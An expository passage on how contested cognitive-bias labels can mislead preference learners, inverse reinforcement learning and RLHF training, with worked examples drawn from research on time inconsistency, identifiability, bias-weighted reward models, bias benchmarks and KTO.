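Anchoring has survived several of these tests. In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asking what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. Participants could not reasonably have learned anything about the answer from the wheel, although they might have from an experimenter's choice of words. Neither payment for accuracy nor the very high stakes in Nairobi removed the effect.

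The conjunction error has also held up, though fewer people make it when they bet or read a clearer version of the question. Many still do, and students with higher test scores make it less often. Base-rate neglect also persisted when stakes were high, but the evidence that it is a real error is a little weaker because comparisons by ability gave mixed results and participants may doubt the experimenter's account of how a case was chosen.

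### Which tests would have caught the hot-hand error

Simulating shooters with a constant hit rate would have exposed the problem in 1985, as would a permutation test. Flipping coins would have worked equally well because it removes the supposed cause. Coins have no hot hand, yet repeated runs of a hundred flips give the same negative difference on average.

By comparing short sessions with long ones, researchers could have noticed that steady players' results depended on how long they shot. For a steady 50 percent shooter, the expected difference is 8 points below zero with 100 shots but less than 1 point below with 1,000. Researchers could also have mistaken the higher figure in long sessions for a hot hand that takes time to develop.

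The other tests would not have revealed the error. Avugos and colleagues repeated the experiment with Olympic-level players and made the same mistake. Larger bets might have made the players concentrate, but would not have corrected the statistic. Comparing people by ability could even have made the label seem better supported, since people with statistical training were probably the most likely to accept that a steady shooter's expected difference was zero.

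Showing fans the analysis would have been no better as a test, since those who changed their minds would have given up a true belief because of a faulty calculation. Red Auerbach, who had coached the Celtics to nine championships, dismissed the study. Under a reflection test, his response would have counted as refusing to correct a mistake.

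## How a preference learner can misread sensible choices

A researcher who doubts a bias label can shuffle the data, change the situation or question the participants. A preference learner usually has only a record of what someone did and the bias model its designer chose. If the designer relied on a mistaken label, the learner will apply it to every choice in the record, and an assistant that uses the results may act against the person's interests.

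Many preference learners use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function (how much a person values each outcome) from the person's actions. These methods assume that people are noisily rational and know how their environment really works, according to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025).

### Donuts and vegetables

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman describe an early learner with a bias model that also includes systematic errors. Their imaginary people walk around a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. The learner has to infer from their routes which restaurant they like best. It works in four steps:

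1. List the possible people. Each is a combination of utilities (how much the person enjoys each restaurant), beliefs about which restaurants are open, a discount rate *k*, a reliability β and a type. One type doesn't discount at all. A "naive" hyperbolic discounter expects to stick to her plans, while a "sophisticated" one foresees that she may not.
2. Give every combination a prior probability. Evans and colleagues treated all values within a set range as equally likely.
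3. Calculate how probable the observed moves would be for each combination, using noisy rationality with discounted values.
4. Multiply each prior by the result of step 3, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In symbols,

P(person | moves) ∝ P(moves | person) × P(person).

This gives a joint posterior, which is a probability for every combination of values, beliefs and bias.

Suppose a man sets out for a cafe but turns into a donut store on the way. He can't have wanted a donut all along, because he ignored a nearer branch of the same store. Suppose also that at the start the nearer branch is 4 steps away, the other branch 5 and the cafe 7, and that the discount rate *k* is 1 per step. If the cafe is worth 10 units and a donut 6, the cafe's discounted value is 10/8 = 1.25 and the nearer donut's is 6/5 = 1.2, so he heads for the cafe. Four steps later, the second branch is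 1 step away and the cafe 3. The discounted values are now 3 for the donut and 2.5 for the cafe, so he gives in. With these distances and a cafe worth 10, he would behave this way only if a donut were worth between 5 and 6.25 units. From this one walk, the learner can infer that he is probably naive and likes the cafe better, but not vastly better, unless he moves largely at random.

Evans and colleagues then gave their learner data on three walks by one person. Two ended at the donut store. On the other, she avoided the store by taking a longer route to the cafe. A learner that doesn't model time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the detour as random error. Their learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the cafe, because the detour makes sense for someone who wants to eat there but doesn't trust herself near donuts.

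They also asked 50 people, and 54 percent agreed that she prefers the cafe. This is weak support, because 50 people guessing at random would produce a majority at least that large about a third of the time. But the judges had seen her choose donuts twice as often as the cafe, so even an equal split suggests that people don't infer preferences just by counting choices. The judges' agreement with the learner can't show that either is right, because the walker is imaginary and has no true preference. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgement.

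People were less likely to suggest temptation when they knew less about the walker. In one experiment, 120 people had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice and knew that he had accurate information. They rated temptation the best explanation of his route. People without this background more often suggested that he didn't know about the nearer branch or preferred the second one. The learner also ranked these explanations above time inconsistency, which fits the moves only if the utilities fall in a narrow range. A learner can therefore favour an ordinary explanation over a bias, but only if its designer has included the ordinary one.

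### A promise that might fail

Suppose the designer has left it out. The woman who chose between $60 and $100 doesn't mind waiting. She discounts promised money at *k* = 0.2 a month only because she fears she won't be paid.

A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting but assumes that every promised reward arrives would infer present bias from her choices. She takes $60 now over $100 in six months, but she prefers $100 in eighteen months to $60 in twelve. An exponential discounter would not choose this way, but a hyperbolic discounter with any *k* above 1/9 a month would. With more of her choices, the learner would settle on *k* = 0.2 and predict her answers very well, because her fear of default and the inferred bias produce the same formula. The designer could not tell from the learner's accuracy that anything was wrong.

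This learner treats *k* as an error rather than as part of what she wants. It infers that she really wants the $100 and takes the $60 only because it is tempting. An assistant that relied on this inference would therefore lock in the later reward. But she values the promise of $100 at only $45.50, because she thinks it has a 45.5 percent chance of being kept. By her own estimate, the assistant would leave her $14.50 worse off than if she had taken the $60.

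Some further observations would separate the two explanations, though others would not:

| Observation | If she fears default | If she is naive and present-biased |
|---|---|---|
| A new stranger offers $60 now or $100 in six months | Takes $60 | Takes $60 |
| The original promise has lasted a year and the $60 is due | Waits | Takes $60 |
| A bank guarantees the $100 | Waits | Takes $60 |
| Someone asks how likely the $100 is to arrive | About 45 percent | Close to 100 percent |

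Suppose a learner starts with even odds on the two explanations, and each kind of person makes the choice in the table 90 percent of the time. Offers from new strangers leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. If she waits after a year, the probability that she fears default rises to 90 percent, and if she also waits when a bank guarantees the money, it rises to nearly 99 percent. But the learner in the example never considered default, so it gives that explanation a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

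Even the observation after a year could mislead a learner with a richer list of types. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, add a "resolute" hyperbolic discounter, who keeps to her original plan even after her preferences change. In their gym example, joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is +30. With a discount curve of 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = +1 at the start. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A resolute person joins and exercises, a naive one joins and goes home, and a sophisticated one never joins.

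A hyperbolic discounter who sticks to her plans would take $60 from a new stranger but keep waiting for the $100 she had planned on. The woman who fears default would do the same. To tell them apart, the learner would need to see what each chooses when a bank guarantees the payment, or ask whether she trusts the stranger to pay.

### Seventy-thirty choices

A learner that assumes noisy rationality can also misread people, even without a mistaken bias label. Suppose a player earns 10 cents for each correct prediction of a light that is green 70 percent of the time. Predicting green is worth 4 cents more than predicting red, on average. She matches probabilities, predicting green 70 percent of the time. If the learner assumes that β is 1 when value is measured in cents, it infers that predicting green is worth only ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, cents more to her than predicting red. It concludes that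 she values a correct prediction at only about 2 cents, when she actually values it at 10.

Changing the odds would hardly reveal this mistake. If green came up 80 percent of the time, the learner would forecast that she predicts green 78 percent of the time, close to a matcher's 80 percent. Doubling the prize at the original odds is a better test, because the learner would then forecast 84 percent green, while a strict matcher would stay at 70 percent.

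The misreading does more harm when matching is sensible. Once the ten foragers have split seven to three, neither patch is better for any of them. A forager who divides his days 70:30 would still appear to prefer the richer patch by 0.85 units. If an assistant sent him there every day because of this apparent preference, and the other nine kept dividing their days 70:30, the patch would often be slightly overcrowded.

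Economists use the same formula without assuming that people make errors. In their version, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, people always choose the option that is best for them at that moment, and their choices look random only because an outsider can't see all their reasons.

The two interpretations can lead an assistant to opposite actions. Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 70 percent of days and cycles on the rest. With β = 1, the bus is worth 0.85 units more on average. If cycling is a random mistake, an assistant that booked the bus every day would make her 0.25 units a day better off (0.3 × 0.85). If she cycles for good reasons that the learner can't see, such as fine weather, the same bookings would leave her 0.36 units a day worse off under the distribution these models assume. The learner can't tell which interpretation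 is right from a record of which days she cycled, unless the record also includes information about her reasons.

### Errors mistaken for values

A designer who responds by removing biases from the model and treating every consistent choice as a sign of what the person values can do as much harm. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A learner could predict this person's smoking perfectly and still be wrong to conclude that the person values it.

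A second woman also takes $60 now over $100 in six months. A bank has guaranteed the $100, and she had planned to wait for it, but she changed her mind once the $60 was within reach. A learner that assumes she is a rational exponential discounter infers that each six-month delay removes at least 40 percent of a reward's value. At that rate, $100,000 in ten years would be worth at most $3.66 to her today. An assistant that accepted this figure would advise her not to save for a retirement ten years away.

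In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much such mistakes matter. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true values, so there would be nothing to check the learner's answers against. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and hyperbolic discounting. In one set of tests, each simulated person moved around a small random world, and the learner had to work out which of 64 reward functions that person had.

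A learner that treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. A learner that modelled the right kind of bias but got its strength wrong still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This is a strong argument for modelling the biases people have.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, if the learner has the correct bias model. In their driving example, a far-sighted driver does the same thing whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and otherwise stays in lane, so her behaviour reveals the preference. In the random worlds, this advantage appeared for seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at one or more strengths of each. The advantage depends on choosing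 the right bias, and the simulations can't show how often a designer would do that for a real person.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

It would be convenient if a learner could work out from behaviour alone which choices are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's values into actions, including all of that person's biases. For any behaviour and any set of values, some planner connects the two. The woman who takes the $60 might

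- be perfectly rational and value doing exactly what she does,
- value the opposite and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants, or
- value nothing at all and act by reflex.

All three explanations fit everything she has done and everything she will do, so watching her for longer doesn't help.

Scientists usually avoid absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, the absurd explanations are among the simplest, because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour itself. Simplicity also can't be used to distinguish a reasonable explanation from its mirror image, in which the person wants the reverse and the planner pursues the reverse of what she wants. The reversals add only two minus signs to the program, so the two explanations are about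 equally simple.

They argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a human being is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation and explain, for example, why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The formal results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic account is very short.

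A learner therefore needs assumptions about values or planners that observation can't supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People must share some of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational, but they don't share all of them. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

Preference learning is still possible despite the theorem, because every practical learner starts with some assumptions. However, the theorem makes a mistaken bias label a more serious problem. Psychologists withdrew or revised some labels after running new experiments, but a learner that treats the label as a fixed assumption can't correct it by collecting more of the same data. Even asking the woman whether she trusts the promise helps only if the learner assumes that she means what she says.

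Armstrong and Mindermann consider a general way to avoid labelling biases, by treating them as the best use of limited mental effort in the environments where people evolved. They doubt anyone could do this in practice. The approach also assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which is false.

The absurd explanations may seem easy to rule out by common sense. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found a similar problem with two explanations that are both plausible. Their user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and learns from the results. She perceives a success as a success with probability *u* and mistakes a failure for a success with probability *v*. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, she experiences a success rate of

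uμ + v(1 − μ).

Suppose she notices every success but remembers half of all failures as successes. Options that work 40 and 60 percent of the time seem to her to work 70 and 80 percent of the time. An unbiased user whose options really work 70 and 80 percent of the time would behave exactly the same way. An observer who sees just the choices can only guess which user it is watching. In simulations, the classifiers that Biechy and colleagues tried were right 50 percent of the time.

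An observer who also sees the outcomes is much better off. Similarly, a learner that knew how often strangers kept their promises could check whether the first woman's caution was reasonable.

### When a slightly wrong model is good enough

Designers will never have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this.

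When people can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, Hong and colleagues can take any data and any bias model and construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose values are very different from those the learner infers. The squared error in the inferred values is more than half of the largest possible. The constructed person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues consider this pattern unlikely in practice.

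The encouraging result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead her to choose vanilla. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in values ≤ (2/c) × D,

where *D* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the person's real choice probabilities are from those the model would predict from her true values. The constant *c* measures how sharply the probability of her choices depends on her values.

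Suppose noisy rationality with β = 1 predicts that a woman will take the better of two options 70 percent of the time, but she is more reliable and takes it 76 percent of the time. *D* is then about 0.009. If the options never differ by more than 2 units, *c* is about 0.105 and the expected squared error is at most 0.17, which allows a typical error of about 0.4 units. The learner's actual error is 0.3 units, because it infers a difference of 1.15 when the true difference is 0.85. Hong and colleagues tested simulated and real people and found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred values.

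Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are much less optimistic. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, according to how differently they rank ways of behaving. If the learner has even slightly the wrong discount rate, or slightly the wrong probabilities for what follows an action, they can't guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is below 0.5. At that distance, the inferred values are almost unrelated to the true ones. A learner that ignores the risk of default has the wrong probabilities.

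Suppose a woman values a reward one year away at 90 percent of an immediate one. Any description of her values could be altered by adding a loss of 90,000 units whenever she enters a certain situation, always followed a year later by a gain of 100,000. The loss and gain cancel out for her, so nobody could tell from her behaviour whether the original or the altered description was correct. But if an assistant used the altered description to plan for her, with a discount factor of 95 percent instead of 90, the addition would be worth 5,000 units and might outweigh everything else.

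The same ambiguity affects learners that have identified a bias correctly. Skalse and Abate (2025) suppose that a learner has unlimited data and knows exactly how a person discounts. If the person discounts hyperbolically, the learner still can't infer enough about her values from her behaviour to find the best plan for an exponential discounter with the same values. A designer who regards hyperbolic discounting as an error would want that plan. The result applies to nearly every environment in which actions affect what happens next.

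These findings don't contradict those of Hong and colleagues, who assume that only one set of values fits the data best. That assumption rules out the invisible additions that Skalse and Abate's results depend on. The pessimistic results describe the worst case over every possible reward function, and few people can have enormous losses and gains that cancel. But Hong and colleagues' assumption also excludes ordinary cases in which two explanations, such as present bias and fear of default, fit equally well, so their bound doesn't apply to those cases.

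### Learning the bias from data

A learner could also discover people's biases instead of assuming them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) begins with a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The likely cause is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A learner that assumed hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that he enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

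Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan, and used it to infer what those people valued. There were twelve kinds of people: a rational one, five with different biases, and a noisier version of each. The researchers then calculated how much reward an ideal planner would earn for these people by following the inferred values:

| Source of the bias model | Percentage of possible reward |
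|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67 |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 80 |
| Learned from tasks with known values | 90 |
| Learned, starting from near-rationality | 86 |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 3 |

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would predict the result in the last row, because without a normative assumption nothing favored the true values. The result in the third row also depends on an assumption. The learner was given the true values for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks, and for real people somebody would have to decide what those values were.

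Most of the lost reward in the first row came from random error. When people were biased but made no random errors, a learner that assumed they were perfectly rational earned 83 to 88 percent of the possible reward, about the same as with rational people. When people did make random errors, it sometimes earned less than 10 percent. Bias may have done unusually little harm in this task, as Shah and colleagues suggest, because a biased person who eventually reached the best location still revealed where it was.

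Learning the bias also introduced error, because the neural network was an imperfect planner. For a perfectly rational person, the network achieved about 87 percent of the possible reward, compared with 98 percent for an exact calculation. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers would need to combine data with knowledge of real human biases, at least until better networks were available.

Some errors disappear as people gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies a learner that watches someone who is still discovering how to act well. In one version, the gap between the person's average loss and that of the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the person's values and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. A player who at first matches probabilities but eventually always predicts green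 would meet this condition. But some players never settle on green even after long practice, so their later choices would be little better than their early ones as evidence of what they wanted.

### Testing and asking

A learner can sometimes escape these limits by changing what happens to the user. Biechy and colleagues tried this with confirmation bias, in which a user discounts evidence against what she already believes. Their learner makes an option fail repeatedly, and a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased one would have given up. In simulations, the learner needed 16 rounds to reliably tell the two apart when it could force the user to keep trying the option, and 27 when it had to wait for her to choose it.

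The method doesn't work for every bias. If a user never mistakes a failure for a success but overlooks a fixed share of her successes, the observer learns nothing from forced failures. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that real users would not tolerate 16 failures in a row, and say that systems should never fabricate outcomes.

Asking a question is gentler, and the example of $60 or $100 shows roughly what an answer is worth. Suppose a woman prefers the $60, and an assistant thinks it equally likely that she has good reason to fear default and that she is present-biased about a safe promise. Always taking the $60 gives her $60. Always locking in the later reward gives her $100 if the promise is safe and a promise worth $45.50 if it isn't, an average of about $73. If only money counts, and not any objection she has to being overruled, locking in the later reward pays whenever the chance of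 present bias exceeds 27 percent. An assistant that first found out which case it faced would take the $60 only when her fear was justified, and would get her an average of $80. It should therefore be willing to spend up to about $7 of her money to find out whether she trusts the man who made the promise.

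## Bias labels in language-model training

An assistant can ask one woman whether she trusts a stranger's promise. Language-model developers have a much harder time finding this out, because they learn from many people's choices and usually have no record of why people made them.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, so that its scores predict people's picks. It relies on noisy rationality, which for two options becomes

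P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × (score of A − score of B)),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that it produces answers with high scores.

This last step can magnify a common mistake. If three people in four prefer answer A to answer B and β is 1, the best-fitting scores put A above B by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. These scores describe the people accurately, but because A's score is higher, the language model learns to give A nearly every time.

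### Giving suspect preferences less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to prevent this by giving each comparison its own β. A second language model estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely it is that a person's preference reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison's β is then

β = logistic(k × (θ − bias score)),

where θ is the score at which β falls to one half and *k* controls how sharply it falls. A comparison with a β near zero has almost no influence on the reward model, so β works as a weight.

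With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a bias score of 0.9 gives a weight of about 0.02, and a score of 0.1 gives about 0.98. Suppose three people prefer an answer that looks biased (0.9) and a fourth prefers the other answer (0.1). The three have a combined weight of about 0.05 against the fourth person's 0.98, so the reward model scores the fourth person's answer higher. In their main experiment, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, which makes the weight drop sharply, from 0.95 at a score of 0.3 to 0.05 at a score of 0.5.

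The bias score depends on which answer the person chose. If someone avoids the trap in a misleading question, her choice therefore keeps nearly full weight, and it is especially informative. When the researchers scored only the question, the method brought no improvement.

They tested it on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The smaller set has 205 questions on eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy (the belief that black is due after a run of reds), overconfidence and the conjunction fallacy. The larger set has 30,000 questions on 30 biases. They dropped one of these, stereotyping, because it is a social bias. They reduced each question to two options, one correct and one biased.

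No people took part. The researchers simulated human feedback by including three comparisons in which the biased option won for every one in which the correct option won. They then trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it on 2,900 new questions from the larger set. Before this training, it chose the correct option 42.4 percent of the time. These are the results afterwards, with different mixtures of labels:

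| Correct to biased labels | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The fixed-β model shows that ordinary training can turn a majority error into a rule. The adjusted version does far better, but the untuned model's 42.4 percent is a weak baseline, because random guessing would get about 50 percent on questions with two options.

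The average also combines very different results for different biases. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β model for each of the 21 biases that the scoring model recognised more than 85 percent of the time. For the four biases on which the scoring model did little better than guess, accuracy rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues note that performance on these four did not get worse, but they are comparing it with a model that was almost always wrong. The untuned model would probably have done better.

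Results from the smaller set are less certain. Accuracy was 49.2 percent, about 8 points above the untuned model, but with only 21 test questions the difference was not statistically significant. The model trained on this set also did better on anchoring questions from the larger set, with 44.3 percent correct compared with 37.7 percent, though both figures are below the 50 percent expected from a coin flip.

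### What the accuracy figure measures

The 67.6 percent figure is the share of answers that matched the option the dataset marks as least biased. The same markings determined which preferences counted as biased in training, so the result shows that the model learned the labels, but not that each label is correct. If someone in 2010 had added the hot-hand fallacy to the list, with "his chances haven't changed" as the correct answer, the method could have taught the model that answer too, and its measured accuracy would have gone up.

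For the larger set, Horter and colleagues checked the scoring model against 20 labelled examples of each bias. If its scores for a bias tended to contradict the labels, they reversed the scores. This is sensible when the scoring model is wrong, but if the label were wrong, it would reverse correct scores and make the bad label harder to notice.

The researchers also added random noise to the bias scores. They calculated that the new weights still did more good than harm when the scoring model identified the biased answer only 57 percent of the time. A mistaken label differs from random noise because it causes errors that are all in the same direction.

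The filter is useful, however, when the label is sound. Suppose a user asks whether a fair coin is more likely to land tails after five heads, and three-quarters of raters prefer the answer that tails is due. The question says that the coin is fair, so nothing about the raters' circumstances could make them right. Ordinary training would teach the model the gambler's fallacy, and the filter would prevent that. Horter and colleagues are also concerned with medicine, where a doctor may focus on the asthma in a patient's chart and overlook signs of heart failure. The filter seems to have few side effects, since the trained model did about as well as the untuned one on a general test of truthfulness.

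### Overruling the raters

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that a language model that reinterprets people's preferences may be paternalistic. They reply that they reinterpret preferences only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that developers should not pass human shortcuts on to a model without thinking, because users may accept its answers with little questioning.

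Hyperbolic discounting, which is on the larger set's list, is a difficult case for this defence. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the test design. A model counts as biased if it takes a smaller immediate reward over a larger later one, but would wait for the larger one when both are far in the future. The design specifies the amounts and dates of the payments, but not how certain they are.

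The woman who feared that a stranger would break his promise gave these answers, and both were correct. Suppose raters compare two pieces of advice for her, one to take $60 now and the other to wait six months for $100. Suppose also that the scoring model gives a preference for the first a bias score of 0.9 and a preference for the second 0.1. Even with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, the reward model will score the advice to wait higher unless the raters who prefer the $60 outnumber the others by about 55 to 1. With the settings from the main experiment, they would have to outnumber them by more than three million to one.

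The defence fails here because the experiments show that people discount this way, but not that doing so is wrong when a promise may fail. The defence would be much stronger if the question said that a bank had guaranteed both payments. Even then, taking the $60 is inconsistent only when combined with the answer about the distant rewards, and the method scores each comparison separately. Trusting users would accept a mistaken filter's advice just as readily, so the point about them is also an argument against such a filter.

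### Benchmarks for human-like biases

Malberg and colleagues built their questions to test language models and asked others to use them only for evaluation. Horter and colleagues got special permission to train on them. To choose the biases, Malberg and colleagues ranked the 188 in a chart by how many management publications mentioned each. They kept the 30 most frequently mentioned, after excluding a few that they couldn't test or that duplicated others. This procedure selects labels that managers hear about, whether or not later research has supported them.

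Each test compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. In several, a sensible person could give the answers that count as biased:

| Label | Answer that counts as biased | A good reason to give it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Taking a risk more readily after a new rule makes it safer | The risk is smaller |
| Availability | Raising an estimate after hearing of a recent case | The case is evidence |
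| Illusion of control | Expecting to beat a typical 50 percent success rate at a very familiar activity | Experience may help |
| Anchoring | Changing a budget after the question "more than 87 percent?" | The number may hint at what is normal |

For availability, someone who considers every possible rate of late deliveries from a supplier equally likely should estimate 50 percent, then raise her estimate to 67 percent after hearing of one late delivery. The anchor in the anchoring test is not obviously random, unlike the number from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. Malberg and colleagues themselves mention that economists have explained risk compensation as rational.

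The loss-aversion test contains an arithmetic error. It offers a choice between a certain gain and a gamble with an even chance of winning a multiple of that gain or losing an amount equal to it. The design allows any multiple above 2 and describes the gamble as more profitable on average, but this is true only if the multiple exceeds 3. If the certain gain is $100 and the multiple is 2.5, the gamble wins $250 or loses $100, an average gain of only $75. When the multiple is below 3, the test records loss aversion in a model that always takes the certain gain, even though that choice maximizes its average winnings.

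Malberg and colleagues found evidence of all 30 biases in at least some of the 20 models they tested, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. They also report an absolute score that ignores the direction of each error. The models' average scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.41, while a program that picked answers at random scored 0.54. The absolute score therefore counts random error as bias, a confusion of random with systematic error that Gigerenzer criticizes. The random program averages about zero on the scores that keep the direction, so those scores avoid this problem.

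The smaller set of questions, from *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), has more defensible answers, because 105 of its 205 questions are about misjudged probabilities, where the correct answer often follows from the problem. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, got 33 percent of all the questions right. Its score rose to 68 percent when the prompt told it to check for cognitive biases in general, and to 79 percent when the prompt named the relevant bias.

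These gains show that a correct warning can help a great deal. But every question targets a bias, so the test can't show how often the same warning would make a sensible answer worse. Citing Gigerenzer, Zhong and colleagues argue that some biases are useful shortcuts and that developers should not try to remove them all. In Horter and colleagues' training data, however, each pair has one right answer and one biased one, so a biased answer never counts as right.

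Later studies have continued to use such labels. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which investigates where language models' biases come from, takes 30 of its 32 biases and their scoring from Malberg and colleagues. One of the two additions is the certainty effect, another label that depends on a disputed norm. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.8 million responses from 45 models and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases. Their list of eight biases includes "prospect theory", which is a theory of how people choose rather than a bias.

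### Building prospect theory into training

Other researchers have used prospect theory as a guide to what people value. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of the theory, the typical person values a gain of *x* dollars at x^0.88 and a loss of *x* dollars at −2.25 × x^0.88. Winning $10 therefore has a value of 7.6, and losing $10 has a value of −17.1. Horter and colleagues cite this asymmetry as one of the distortions in human feedback, whereas KTO is meant to maximize value as people perceive it, including the asymmetry.

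The method needs no comparisons, only a record of whether each answer was good or bad. It works in three steps:

1. Calculate *r*, the logarithm of how much likelier the model has become to give this answer than it was before training.
2. Subtract *z*, an estimate of the average of *r* over the model's answers. This is the reference point that separates gains from losses.
3. Value a good answer at G × logistic(b(r − z)) and a bad one at B × logistic(b(z − r)), then adjust the model to increase the total value.

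Here *b* controls how quickly the value levels off, and *G* and *B* are the weights on good and bad answers. Loss aversion would make *B* larger than *G*. But the default sets both to 1, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training usually works best when good answers get between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. When they gave bad answers twice the weight, the score on a set of difficult reasoning problems fell from 52.6 to 30.5 percent. They suggest that extra weight on bad answers may still help when the main aim is to avoid harms such as toxic language.

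KTO itself worked well. In one experiment, a model trained with it solved 53.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, while one trained with direct preference optimization, a popular method that uses pairs of answers, solved 40 percent. Removing KTO's reference point lowered the score by 4 percentage points, and replacing its S-shaped value curve with one that bends only one way lowered it by 11.

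So two features of prospect theory seem to help, but loss aversion, its best-known bias, mostly does not. Even those two features may help for reasons other than psychology. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the S-shaped curve makes training almost ignore answers with extreme values of *r*, which people may have labelled wrongly. They also concede that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge gambles for money. KTO's success is therefore little evidence that raters are loss-averse, and no evidence about whether loss aversion is a mistake.

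Later papers treat the method mainly as a practical tool. *MR-Align* (2025) adapts it to make reasoning models more factual and cites its ability to handle unequal numbers of good and bad examples as an advantage. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes another training method, describes the two weights in the same way. If a dataset has one good answer for every ten bad ones, a developer sets *G* to 10 or more so that the good ones count. The weights, which originally represented loss aversion, now mostly correct for an unbalanced dataset.

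### Learning people's rules

A third approach is to learn each person's decision rules from their choices, without filtering out a bias or assuming one in advance. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) do this with choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. Their model first simplifies each fact about a patient and then combines the results. It can learn, for example, that someone cares whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. The model predicted people's choices at least as well as earlier models.

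A designer who expects people to use all the information they have might see ignoring the number of dependents as an error. But the person choosing may have deliberately decided that a parent of one child should not lose out to a parent of four. Her choices alone aren't enough to tell which it is, but Cousins and colleagues produce a rule simple enough to show her, so she can say whether she stands by it.
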